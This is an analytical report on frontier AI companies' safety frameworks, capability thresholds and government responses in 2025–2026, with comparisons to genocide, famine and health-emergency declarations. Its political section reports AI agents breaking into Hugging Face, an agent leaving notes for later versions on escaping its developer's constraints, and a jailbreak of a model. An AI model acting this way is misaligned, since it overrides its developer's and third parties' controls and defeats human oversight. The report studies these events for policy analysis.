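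*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 companies' frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will". Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, the median was 18 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, so a lack of known solutions does not explain most of the low scores. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

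The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than the frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and companies earn credit for answering the survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A grade may therefore partly reflect how much a company agrees with the institute.

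The table combines results from the three studies. The White House figures cover practice up to 2024, the framework scores are for the frameworks' wording in 2025, and the grades are from July 2026.

| Company | White House indicators met | Framework score | Framework grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | C |
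| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest scores in every column. Their frameworks may have made them more careful, or more careful companies may write better frameworks; the scores are consistent with both. Anthropic's framework score is for an earlier version of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

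### How frameworks spread

Anthropic credits its policy with starting a "race to the top". The dates partly support this. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind had one within eight months, by the Seoul summit. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic and write that many of them modelled their frameworks on its policy.

Most companies, however, published their policies only after promising governments that they would. Just three signatories had detailed policies before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). In March 2025, the month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11, one of them a draft from xAI. Eight companies had therefore published in between, and only one more did so in the rest of 2025. A public promise with a deadline seems to have produced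 more policies than Anthropic's example alone, although the example gave companies something to copy.

Law has probably taken over some of this role. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

The spread of safeguards would be better evidence of changed practice than the spread of framework documents, because safeguards cost money to build and run. Anthropic's strongest example is its classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic writes that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its ASL-3 standard, and that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. It had hoped from the start that its policy would require safeguards before a model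 could launch, so that a fast-growing staff would treat them as urgent.

Anthropic's case comes close to passing the test. The company has named a threshold and a safeguard and explained why the threshold led it to build the safeguard. It activated the safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its model had crossed the threshold. xAI is a possible comparison. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure there linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and Stelling and colleagues scored xAI's planned safeguards at 5 percent and Anthropic's at 41 percent. But the two companies differ in many other ways, and Anthropic might have built the classifiers without a written policy. The only direct evidence of its motives is its own account.

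OpenAI's monitoring of Astra is another burden that followed a threshold, though some of what the company did in those weeks was because of the Hugging Face break-in. In both cases the company could accept the burden and still release its model fairly soon.

### Late reports and lapsed promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, in March 2025. About three weeks later, it published the model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests. That August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that the model had undergone safety checks.

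The Seoul text calls for companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it but sets no date for publishing the results, so Google could have kept that promise by testing the model in time and reporting late. Even the later version of Google's own framework, which Stelling and colleagues graded, contains no commitment to publish such reports. The late report therefore does not prove a breach, but it shows that Google did not treat a public safety report as a condition of launch. Readers could not learn from such a report whether the model was near a threshold until people were already using it.

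xAI's conduct with Grok 4 is harder to defend. The company released the model in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds, and that the final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. xAI could say that a draft binds nobody. Even so, the company bore no visible cost when a model passed a published line, and the line then disappeared.

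Google DeepMind also loosened its wording in 2025. Its earlier framework gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example for one AI research threshold, while the next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The new version also allowed the company to justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes may reflect learning, but that outsiders cannot distinguish this from retreat when a company gives no reasons.

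Anthropic gave reasons for removing its pause commitment in February 2026. Two smaller changes in the same revision received less attention, including one to its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 in advance. The company later described capabilities that would require stronger safeguards than ASL-3, but Williams and Freund write that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards, and the 2026 policy no longer mentions them.

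The other change concerned automated research. Under the old policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would have crossed a threshold, and the company would have had to publish an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable. Williams and Freund explain that the new policy dropped this threshold and kept only the higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model with a system card written under the new policy, came out six weeks later. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the higher threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It is unknown whether the model would have crossed the lower threshold, which Anthropic no longer had to assess after February.

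The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe this kind of revision as a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. However, there is much better evidence that promises have eroded than that safeguards have. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. Companies have mostly kept the safeguards they already had in place and withdrawn promises that they had not yet had to carry out and that might have been expensive. If this pattern continues, thresholds will have the least effect at the capability levels that companies expected to be most dangerous.

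### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. This looks like the effect of a capability threshold, since the company found a dangerous capability and gave up sales because of it.

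Yet the policy did not require the restriction. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic also assessed the model against the policy's four threats and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even after a general release.

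Anthropic was worried that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, but its current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and so did not require the restriction. The previous version probably would not have required it either. Williams and Freund note that that version listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment", never as a formal category. The current policy did require Anthropic to publish an analysis of the new model's risks, which takes staff time but is not a reason to withhold a model.

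Anthropic chose to restrict the model and said it did so because attackers could have used it as easily as defenders. Other motives may have contributed.

Commercial interest is the most obvious possible explanation for the restriction. A model too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and early access may have pleased large software companies that could become bigger customers. If Anthropic also lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, it lost fewer sales by waiting. But a shortage of capacity would not explain why the partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. A company whose only problem was limited capacity would have let the highest bidders use the model for anything. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because the restriction itself drew news coverage.

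Fear of liability would have led to much the same decision as concern about attacks. Anthropic's own record of the model's abilities would have helped anyone who sued over an attack. However, California's fines are small, and a negligence claim over purely financial losses would often fail. Only internal records, such as legal advice from before the decision, could show how much fear of liability mattered.

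Government pressure may also have contributed to Anthropic's April decision to hold back Mythos Preview. Government organisations were among the outside testers, so some officials knew about the model before the announcement. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to suspend the model's successor, Fable 5, within days of its public release, citing national security. The order shows the government was willing to intervene, but it came two months after the decision on Mythos Preview, and the system card mentions no official request to hold that model back.

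The danger of cyberattacks remains the best explanation for the restriction, because it fits both the terms and the way the restriction ended. In June Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacked the relevant safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Liability may well have been a second motive, and would have been a reason for the same arrangement.

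Mythos Preview passes the first half of the test, since Anthropic very probably gave up revenue, but no threshold caused it to do so. That also weakens the case that the "Critical" label slowed OpenAI down in August. OpenAI had a written rule for such a model and released Astra four weeks after first failing to rule out the Critical level. Anthropic had no rule for cyber capabilities, yet about two months passed between its announcement of Mythos Preview and its first general release of a comparable model. Astra came later, when safeguards may have been better, so the difference in time is weak evidence of which company was more careful. It suggests, though, that a company's own view of a danger can matter as much as its written threshold.

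A written rule would still have given outsiders a standard they lacked in April for judging when Anthropic could lift its restriction on Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted the model, built safeguards and then released a protected version, in the order an if-then commitment would have required. But its Responsible Scaling Policy set no condition for ending the restriction. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale in May without those safeguards, it would not have violated any cyber threshold in the policy.

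## What the thresholds have changed in politics

A company's rating of its own model can matter in politics if it leads officials to pay attention or act. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon wrote that officials notice some problems through indicators, such as a rising accident rate, and others through focusing events, such as a plane crash. A threshold rating resembles an indicator, while a break-in is a focusing event. Kingdon found that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself and mostly strengthens a concern people already had. A rating could therefore prepare officials to react to a later incident, even if none of them cited the rating.

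Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In this theory, someone presents an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify measures that normal politics would not allow, and succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. An AI company can make such a claim about its model, but only a government can impose the exceptional measure.

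If company labels had this power in 2026, officials would probably have cited them, borrowed their wording, or at least acted soon after a company announced one.

### The June order on "covered frontier models"

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order calls for classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Company frameworks have the same structure, except that the chief executive usually decides.

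Designation as a covered model has much weaker consequences than crossing a threshold in a company framework. The developer may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this arrangement authorizes a licensing or preclearance requirement. Designation could also widen access to a model, because agencies are supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models for their own defence, where appropriate.

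Trump cancelled an earlier, stricter draft of the executive order because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14.

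The order cites no company threshold, test result or incident. Its stated reason is that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". SiliconANGLE (2026) explained the order by pointing to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex operations "with minimal human input". This description is close to OpenAI's definition of "Critical", but OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Any officials who had Mythos Preview in mind were therefore reacting to a description of its capabilities rather than to a threshold rating.

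The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and gave officials until 1 August to set the criteria. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. Because the tests are classified, the public may never learn whether a model that OpenAI calls Critical is also a covered frontier model.

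### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the government used a different power to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account. On 12 June, three days after the models launched, the government issued an export-control directive that cited national security authorities. It required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied.

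Anthropic said it understood that the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. On this account, the government acted on something like a test result, though one about the safeguards rather than a capability threshold. Anthropic objected that the technique involved only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. If so, the suspension denied attackers very little. The government could have replied that a technique that works for minor flaws may also work for serious ones, but whether it would depends on details that neither side made public.

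Of all the government's actions in 2026, the suspension fits securitization theory best. The government invoked national security to take an exceptional measure within days, although Trump had just signed an order that ruled out using the new testing programme to require licences. Anthropic may have contributed by telling the public for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for unrestricted sale. It did so without declaring that any threshold in its policy had been crossed, so the case is better evidence for the effect of warnings in general than of threshold terms.

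The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply. Some developers might hesitate to give the government 30 days with a new model if a bad result could lead to a compulsory suspension, while others might cooperate more closely in the hope of avoiding one.

### The state attorneys general and California's law

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. They based their letter on the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agent carried out more than 17,000 actions by Hugging Face's count. They also cited press reports of earlier warning signs, such as an agent leaving notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. They did not mention the Preparedness Framework or any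 rating, and they wrote four days before OpenAI's first announcement about Astra.

The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to preserve 11 categories of documents. One category covers any policy or procedure for keeping evaluations safe, which probably includes the Preparedness Framework. They also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks "unless and until" it showed it could run them safely. The request has the form of an if-then commitment, although the attorneys general cannot enforce it by letter.

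If OpenAI had stopped every test of this kind on 3 August, it might also have lacked the evidence it needed to apply its own threshold and reach its conclusion about Astra three days later. Nobody can assess whether a model meets a cyber threshold without asking it to attack something, though the attorneys general had good reason to demand better containment.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models bypassing a developer's own security controls. The behavior in the first request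 matches the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. OpenAI did not ask the state to write the "Critical" threshold into the law or attach duties to it.

Still, the request cannot be attributed to the break-in alone. OpenAI made it two weeks after the Astra announcement, when it was already introducing much of this monitoring itself, partly because of Astra. From August on, the rating and the break-in also made each other more credible. OpenAI claimed that its new model might be able to attack well-defended systems unaided, and its earlier models had just broken into another company. OpenAI had also told the White House about Astra's delay, so the rating may have influenced officials without leaving a public record.

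Anthropic offers a rough comparison. According to Engadget, it also disclosed in July that its models had reached three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so it had no "Critical" rating to announce, yet the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed both companies in October. This suggests that incidents were enough to attract an investigation, though the FTC was also asking about consumer protection and might have subpoenaed both companies anyway.

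### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official communications. The order applies as far as the law permits and leaves older regulations and contracts unchanged. He had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between that name and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*) reports that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and that the order cites no other consultation.

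The text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* justifies the change on the general ground that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they first used the term "artificial intelligence". It cites no threshold, test or incident. The newspaper describes the purpose as improving the public's increasingly negative view of the technology. Trump therefore used an alarming-sounding term for nearly the opposite of the purpose that securitization theory describes.

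Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, before the order, that the name already had another meaning. Specialists generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Trump's order instead gives the term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter therefore qualifies as "Super Intelligence", so the term doesn't indicate how dangerous a system is.

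The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition to Congress. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing one. Either change could affect the many federal contracts, grants and reporting duties that rely on the current definition. Mondaq adds that the proposal might override state AI laws, which the order does not mention.

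The White House does not appear to have published a definition by the deadline. Around that time, Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would soon make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

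### Terms in federal bills and the November statement

Members of Congress have also proposed laws on dangerous AI, but none of the proposals covered in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) appears to rely on a company rating such as "High" or "Critical". Some use the companies' broader terms, and others describe similar capabilities in different words.

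| Idea in company frameworks | Counterpart in an order or bill | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" | FRONTIER Act: an activity that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | Same words with "imminent" added; the Secretary of Commerce decides |
| Capability threshold | Executive Order 14409: threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Same idea; the NSA's director decides, using classified tests |
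| "High" or "Critical" in cybersecurity | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: capacity to access secured systems without authorization | A description replaces the rating |
| Self-improvement or automated research | Same bill: ability to accelerate AI research and development | Acceleration replaces a specific multiple or full automation |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Same bill: ability to continue operating if a person tries to shut the system down | One specific behaviour replaces a broad category |

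The difference in wording could have large effects, because many current models probably accelerate AI research to some degree without reaching the twofold or fivefold speed-up in the companies' thresholds. The ban could cover models already on sale if a model had to meet only one of the bill's criteria, but it might cover none if a model had to meet all of them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 23 September. Within a week, Trump had made "superintelligence", the bill's central term, the official name for all AI.

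The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would give a threshold term legal force. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use by emergency order. But a "Critical" rating alone would not justify an order, because the rating describes what a model can do, and the company could argue that its safeguards kept the risk from being imminent.

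Other proposals would be triggered by incidents. Under Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework is closer to a company threshold, because developers would have to report "dangerous cyber capabilities" as well as incidents. Such a rule would probably have required OpenAI to report its August finding about Astra. None of these proposals had become law by mid-November, and their prospects are uncertain because Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress while the president is a Republican.

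Anthropic has also written a bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private draft. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Department of Commerce. The government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

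These figures match California's law, while Anthropic's own policy gives none. Here a company took its threshold from legislators instead of the other way round. The procedure also looks like a response to the June suspension, although Anthropic had outlined its general approach that same month. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge, so an immediate directive like the one against Fable 5 would no longer be possible. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

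Several governments, including those of Canada, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands, joined a France-led statement on AI safety in November. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian company Cohere also endorsed it. Global News reports that the statement calls for "early warning systems" to flag "serious cyber and AI control incidents", so an event triggers a warning rather than a rating.

The signatories also plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which could help outsiders compare a model that one company rates "High" with a model that another company assesses under different terms. But the statement is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

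### Objections to alarming labels

One objection is that the labels are marketing. A developer that rates its model "Critical" in cybersecurity is warning the public, but it is also telling software companies that the model can find flaws other tools miss. The developer chooses the tests and when to announce the results, and limited availability may make the product more attractive. Because a true claim can also be good advertising, proving that the model has the capability would not settle why the developer announced it.

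According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down the company's warnings, apparently because they thought the warnings were bad for business. Another investor called the warnings credible and doubted that anyone else in the industry would speak so candidly. Investors have their own interests, so neither view proves much. OpenAI's delay of Astra and the June suspension, which took two of Anthropic's models away from every customer days after their launch, are better evidence. These losses make a pure marketing motive less likely but don't rule it out, because the companies could have misjudged how officials would react.

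Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI-control company AI Squared, warns that strict rules could also protect large firms from competition. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's proposals for SB 53 would push costs onto smaller developers. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules the year before. Kimura accepts that the safeguards may be necessary anyway.

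The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold of $500 million. According to Baker Botts, the June framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These thresholds protect most start-ups but not the smallest companies above them. If compliance cost every developer $30 million a year, a company with $600 million in revenue would spend 5 percent of it, and one with $60 billion would spend 0.05 percent. A law could reduce this gap by imposing more duties on more capable models, but a small company with a dangerous model would still need expensive safeguards.

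Critics also worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that people already suffer. This is plausible, since officials have limited time and the June order was almost entirely about cybersecurity. But voters in November still acted on local concerns. Crowell & Moring report that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, and that 56 percent of respondents in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Lawmakers can sometimes address both kinds of harm with the same tool. The Congressional Research Service notes that a pending civil rights bill would also require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment.

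The last objection is that people will stop listening if companies repeat the same warning. OpenAI gave at least four models a "Critical" cyber rating between September and November, and its later releases can hardly alarm the public as much as Astra did. A precautionary standard makes this worse. If a company labels every model in which it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, and only 300 of 1,000 such models have it, 700 of the warnings will be false alarms.

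Engineers can apply the required safeguards whether or not the announcement makes news, so repeated warnings need not weaken a company's internal response. If no disaster follows a rating, the safeguards may have worked, so the rating was not necessarily a false alarm. The public would find repeated warnings more useful if companies said each time whether they had found the capability or failed to rule it out, and what had changed since the previous model. OpenAI said which of the two findings applied to Astra.

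## Comparable terms in foreign policy, hunger, health and climate

Governments and international bodies were using alarming terms with uncertain consequences long before AI companies did. Five have a long enough record to compare: genocide, famine, a "public health emergency of international concern", "dangerous" interference with the climate, and the groups into which the World Health Organization's cancer agency sorts chemicals. For each, it helps to know how exactly the term is defined, who applies it, what it formally requires, and what people did after it was applied.

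### Genocide

The 1948 Genocide Convention lists five kinds of act, such as killing members of a group or preventing births within it. These acts are genocide only if the perpetrators intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. The number of victims does not determine whether an act is genocide. In *By Any Other Name*, a study of American practice, Buchwald and Keith (2019) point out that the Khmer Rouge may have caused nearly two million deaths in Cambodia, but that only its attacks on minorities such as the Cham Muslims fit neatly within the definition.

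Courts and politicians apply the term "genocide". The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, requires "fully conclusive" evidence to find that genocide took place. In the United States, the secretary of state usually decides whether to use the term, with advice from the department's lawyers and intelligence analysts. Buchwald and Keith found no written procedure for making this decision and no rule about when an assessment should begin. The decision took about five months for Darfur and up to 16 months for the Islamic State.

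Extremists in Rwanda's government and army began killing Tutsi civilians on the night of 6 April 1994, and American officials had a strong reason to avoid calling it genocide. Ferroggiaro (2001) collected declassified American documents from those weeks. A Pentagon paper of 1 May warned that a genocide finding could commit the government to "do something". On 16 May a State Department lawyer found "little question" that genocidal acts had occurred. Five days later Secretary of State Warren Christopher allowed officials to say that "acts of genocide" had occurred, although an earlier memo had proposed the plainer "genocide has occurred". By then the department's own analysts estimated that between 200,000 and 500,000 people were dead. Democracy Now!'s *Refusing to Call It Genocide* reports that a journalist asked the department's spokesperson how many acts of genocide make a genocide, and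 she said she was not in a position to answer. On 10 June, 65 days after the killing began, Christopher publicly used the word "genocide" without "acts of".

The officials' fear was mainly political. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reports that on 26 May Alan Kreczko, a White House legal adviser, wrote in an email that a finding of genocide would not create a legal obligation to stop it but would "increase political pressure" to act. The memo that Christopher approved took the same view of the law. The American government was already pressing for the withdrawal of UN peacekeepers in mid-April, so avoiding the word "genocide" was probably not the main cause of its inaction. But Buchwald and Keith think that pressure to acknowledge the genocide helped to change that policy, though far too late to stop the killing.

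Ten years later, the US government used the word "genocide" early. A State Department team had interviewed 1,136 refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan. In *The Crisis in Darfur*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Secretary of State Colin Powell (2004) concluded that genocide had been committed and that Sudan's government and an allied militia were responsible. He added that "no new action is dictated by this determination", though he did ask the United Nations to investigate, citing an article of the Genocide Convention that lets states call on UN bodies to act. Campaigners were dismayed, and one told Inter Press Service that "you don't declare genocide and then fail to act".

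Buchwald and Keith believe Powell's finding of genocide still made it harder for the United States to veto the Security Council's referral of Darfur to the International Criminal Court. They also cite a scholar who credits the finding with starting a mass movement that helped win money for peacekeepers. However, a UN commission found too little evidence of genocide in 2005, but stressed that the crimes might be no less serious. Many activists were disappointed with what Powell's finding achieved in Darfur, and some later campaigners gave this as a reason not to seek another.

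The treaty's duty to prevent genocide does not depend on any such determination. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, even outside its territory. How much this requires depends on the state's influence over the likely perpetrators. The duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, so a government can't escape it by avoiding the word "genocide". The court found that Serbia had breached this duty over Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men in 1995. It ordered no compensation, because it could not tell whether Serbian efforts would have prevented the massacre.

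The United States reads the treaty much more narrowly than the court does. According to John Bellinger's *What the 'Genocide' Label Means for U.S. Foreign Policy*, the government has long held that it must prevent and punish genocide only on American territory. Powell was right under that reading that his finding required nothing new, but under the court's reading, any duty the United States had over Darfur would have begun before he announced it.

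If OpenAI's promise to halt work on a Critical model had the same trigger as the court's duty, it would have applied to Astra by 7 August 2026, more than three weeks before the formal designation.

### Famine

Famine has the most exact definition of the five. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, is a system that UN agencies, governments and aid groups use to grade hunger. As FEWS NET (2024), an American early-warning network, explains, an area is in famine when three things are true:

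- At least 20 percent of the population faces an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a camp of 400,000 people, the third condition means 80 deaths a day, or 2,400 a month. A famine classification therefore confirms a disaster already under way. Analysts can use a weaker label, "Famine Likely", when the evidence suggests famine but data are missing.

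An independent panel, the Famine Review Committee, checks whether the evidence meets the thresholds, but the IPC does not declare famines. The affected country's government and UN agencies usually declare a famine together, according to Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?* Governments rarely want to make a declaration because they fear the blame, according to the Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN. This division of work makes famines hard to count. The IPC (2024) lists four past famine classifications, while the Center for Disaster Philanthropy counts three formal declarations up to August 2024 and leaves out South Sudan in 2020.

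Numbers are also of limited use if nobody can collect the data. The committee was "unable to make a determination" in a 2024 analysis of northern Gaza, according to a list of its cases by the World Peace Foundation (2024). Later data led to a finding of famine risk.

A famine declaration "carries no binding obligations" on the UN or its members, UN News (2011) reported when the UN declared famine in Somalia. That declaration still seems to have released money, as funding for the UN's Somalia appeal doubled within days, according to ENN's *Evidence, Analysis, and the Politics of Declaring Famine*. American counter-terrorism law had also made aid workers afraid of prosecution if food reached the armed group al-Shabaab, and World Peace Foundation's *On the Significance of the Declaration of Famine in South Sudan* argues that the declaration pushed the US government to find a way around this.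 A later study estimated that about 258,000 people died in the famine, and aid officials often say that roughly half of them died before the declaration.

Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* reviewed the record since 2011 and found little evidence that funding rose rapidly after any famine declaration except Somalia's. The paper was written in response to journalists and aid leaders who in 2022 wanted a new declaration for Somalia in order to "open up the spigots". ENN reports that South Sudan's overall resources did not change when famine was declared there in 2017. The Better World Campaign still writes that declarations release funding.

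The evidence is fairly weak because it consists of before-and-after comparisons in a handful of countries. If donors respond to an early warning, they will have less left to give after a declaration, and flat funding afterwards would then be a sign that the warning worked. Still, a declaration clearly can't be counted on to bring in money.

In Sudan and Gaza, access mattered at least as much as money. The Famine Review Committee found famine in Sudan's Zamzam camp in August 2024. Two weeks later Sudan's government agreed to reopen an important border crossing from Chad, although diplomats were already pressing it to do so. The government rejected the finding, and in December it stopped cooperating with the IPC. The UN's appeal for Sudan was roughly a third funded in August and about two-thirds funded by the end of the year. The next year's larger appeal received well under half of its target,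 after the United States cut its foreign aid. Action Against Hunger's *What is famine?* listed famine in two regions of Sudan in November 2025, more than a year after the first finding.

The IPC confirmed famine in Gaza on 22 August 2025, as UNICEF USA's *What Is Famine?* records. Israel denied that there was a famine and accused the IPC of lowering its standard. The IPC's cut-off is 30 percent of children acutely malnourished when measured by weight and height, and 15 percent when measured by upper-arm circumference. The analysts used the arm measurements because they lacked enough data on weight and height. Even a numerical threshold can therefore lead to disputes about proxies, similar to those about tests of AI models. Aid increased substantially after a ceasefire in October, and in December the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was still in famine. The ceasefire explains this much better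 than the famine label does. Israel's legal duties to let food in come from the law of war and occupation, and did not depend on the IPC's finding.

### Health emergencies

The International Health Regulations, a treaty binding on nearly every country, define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths. The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an event qualifies after hearing from a committee of outside experts, and may disagree with them. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine members of the committee opposed it and six supported it.

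The WHO's director-general has about as much discretion as OpenAI's chief executive has over the company's own safety group. His incentives are different because he does not profit from the disease, but he depends on governments that may lose trade and tourism if he declares an emergency. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the WHO declared an emergency in August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The Associated Press obtained internal emails showing that senior officials had resisted a declaration in June, partly because it might anger the affected countries and hurt their economies.

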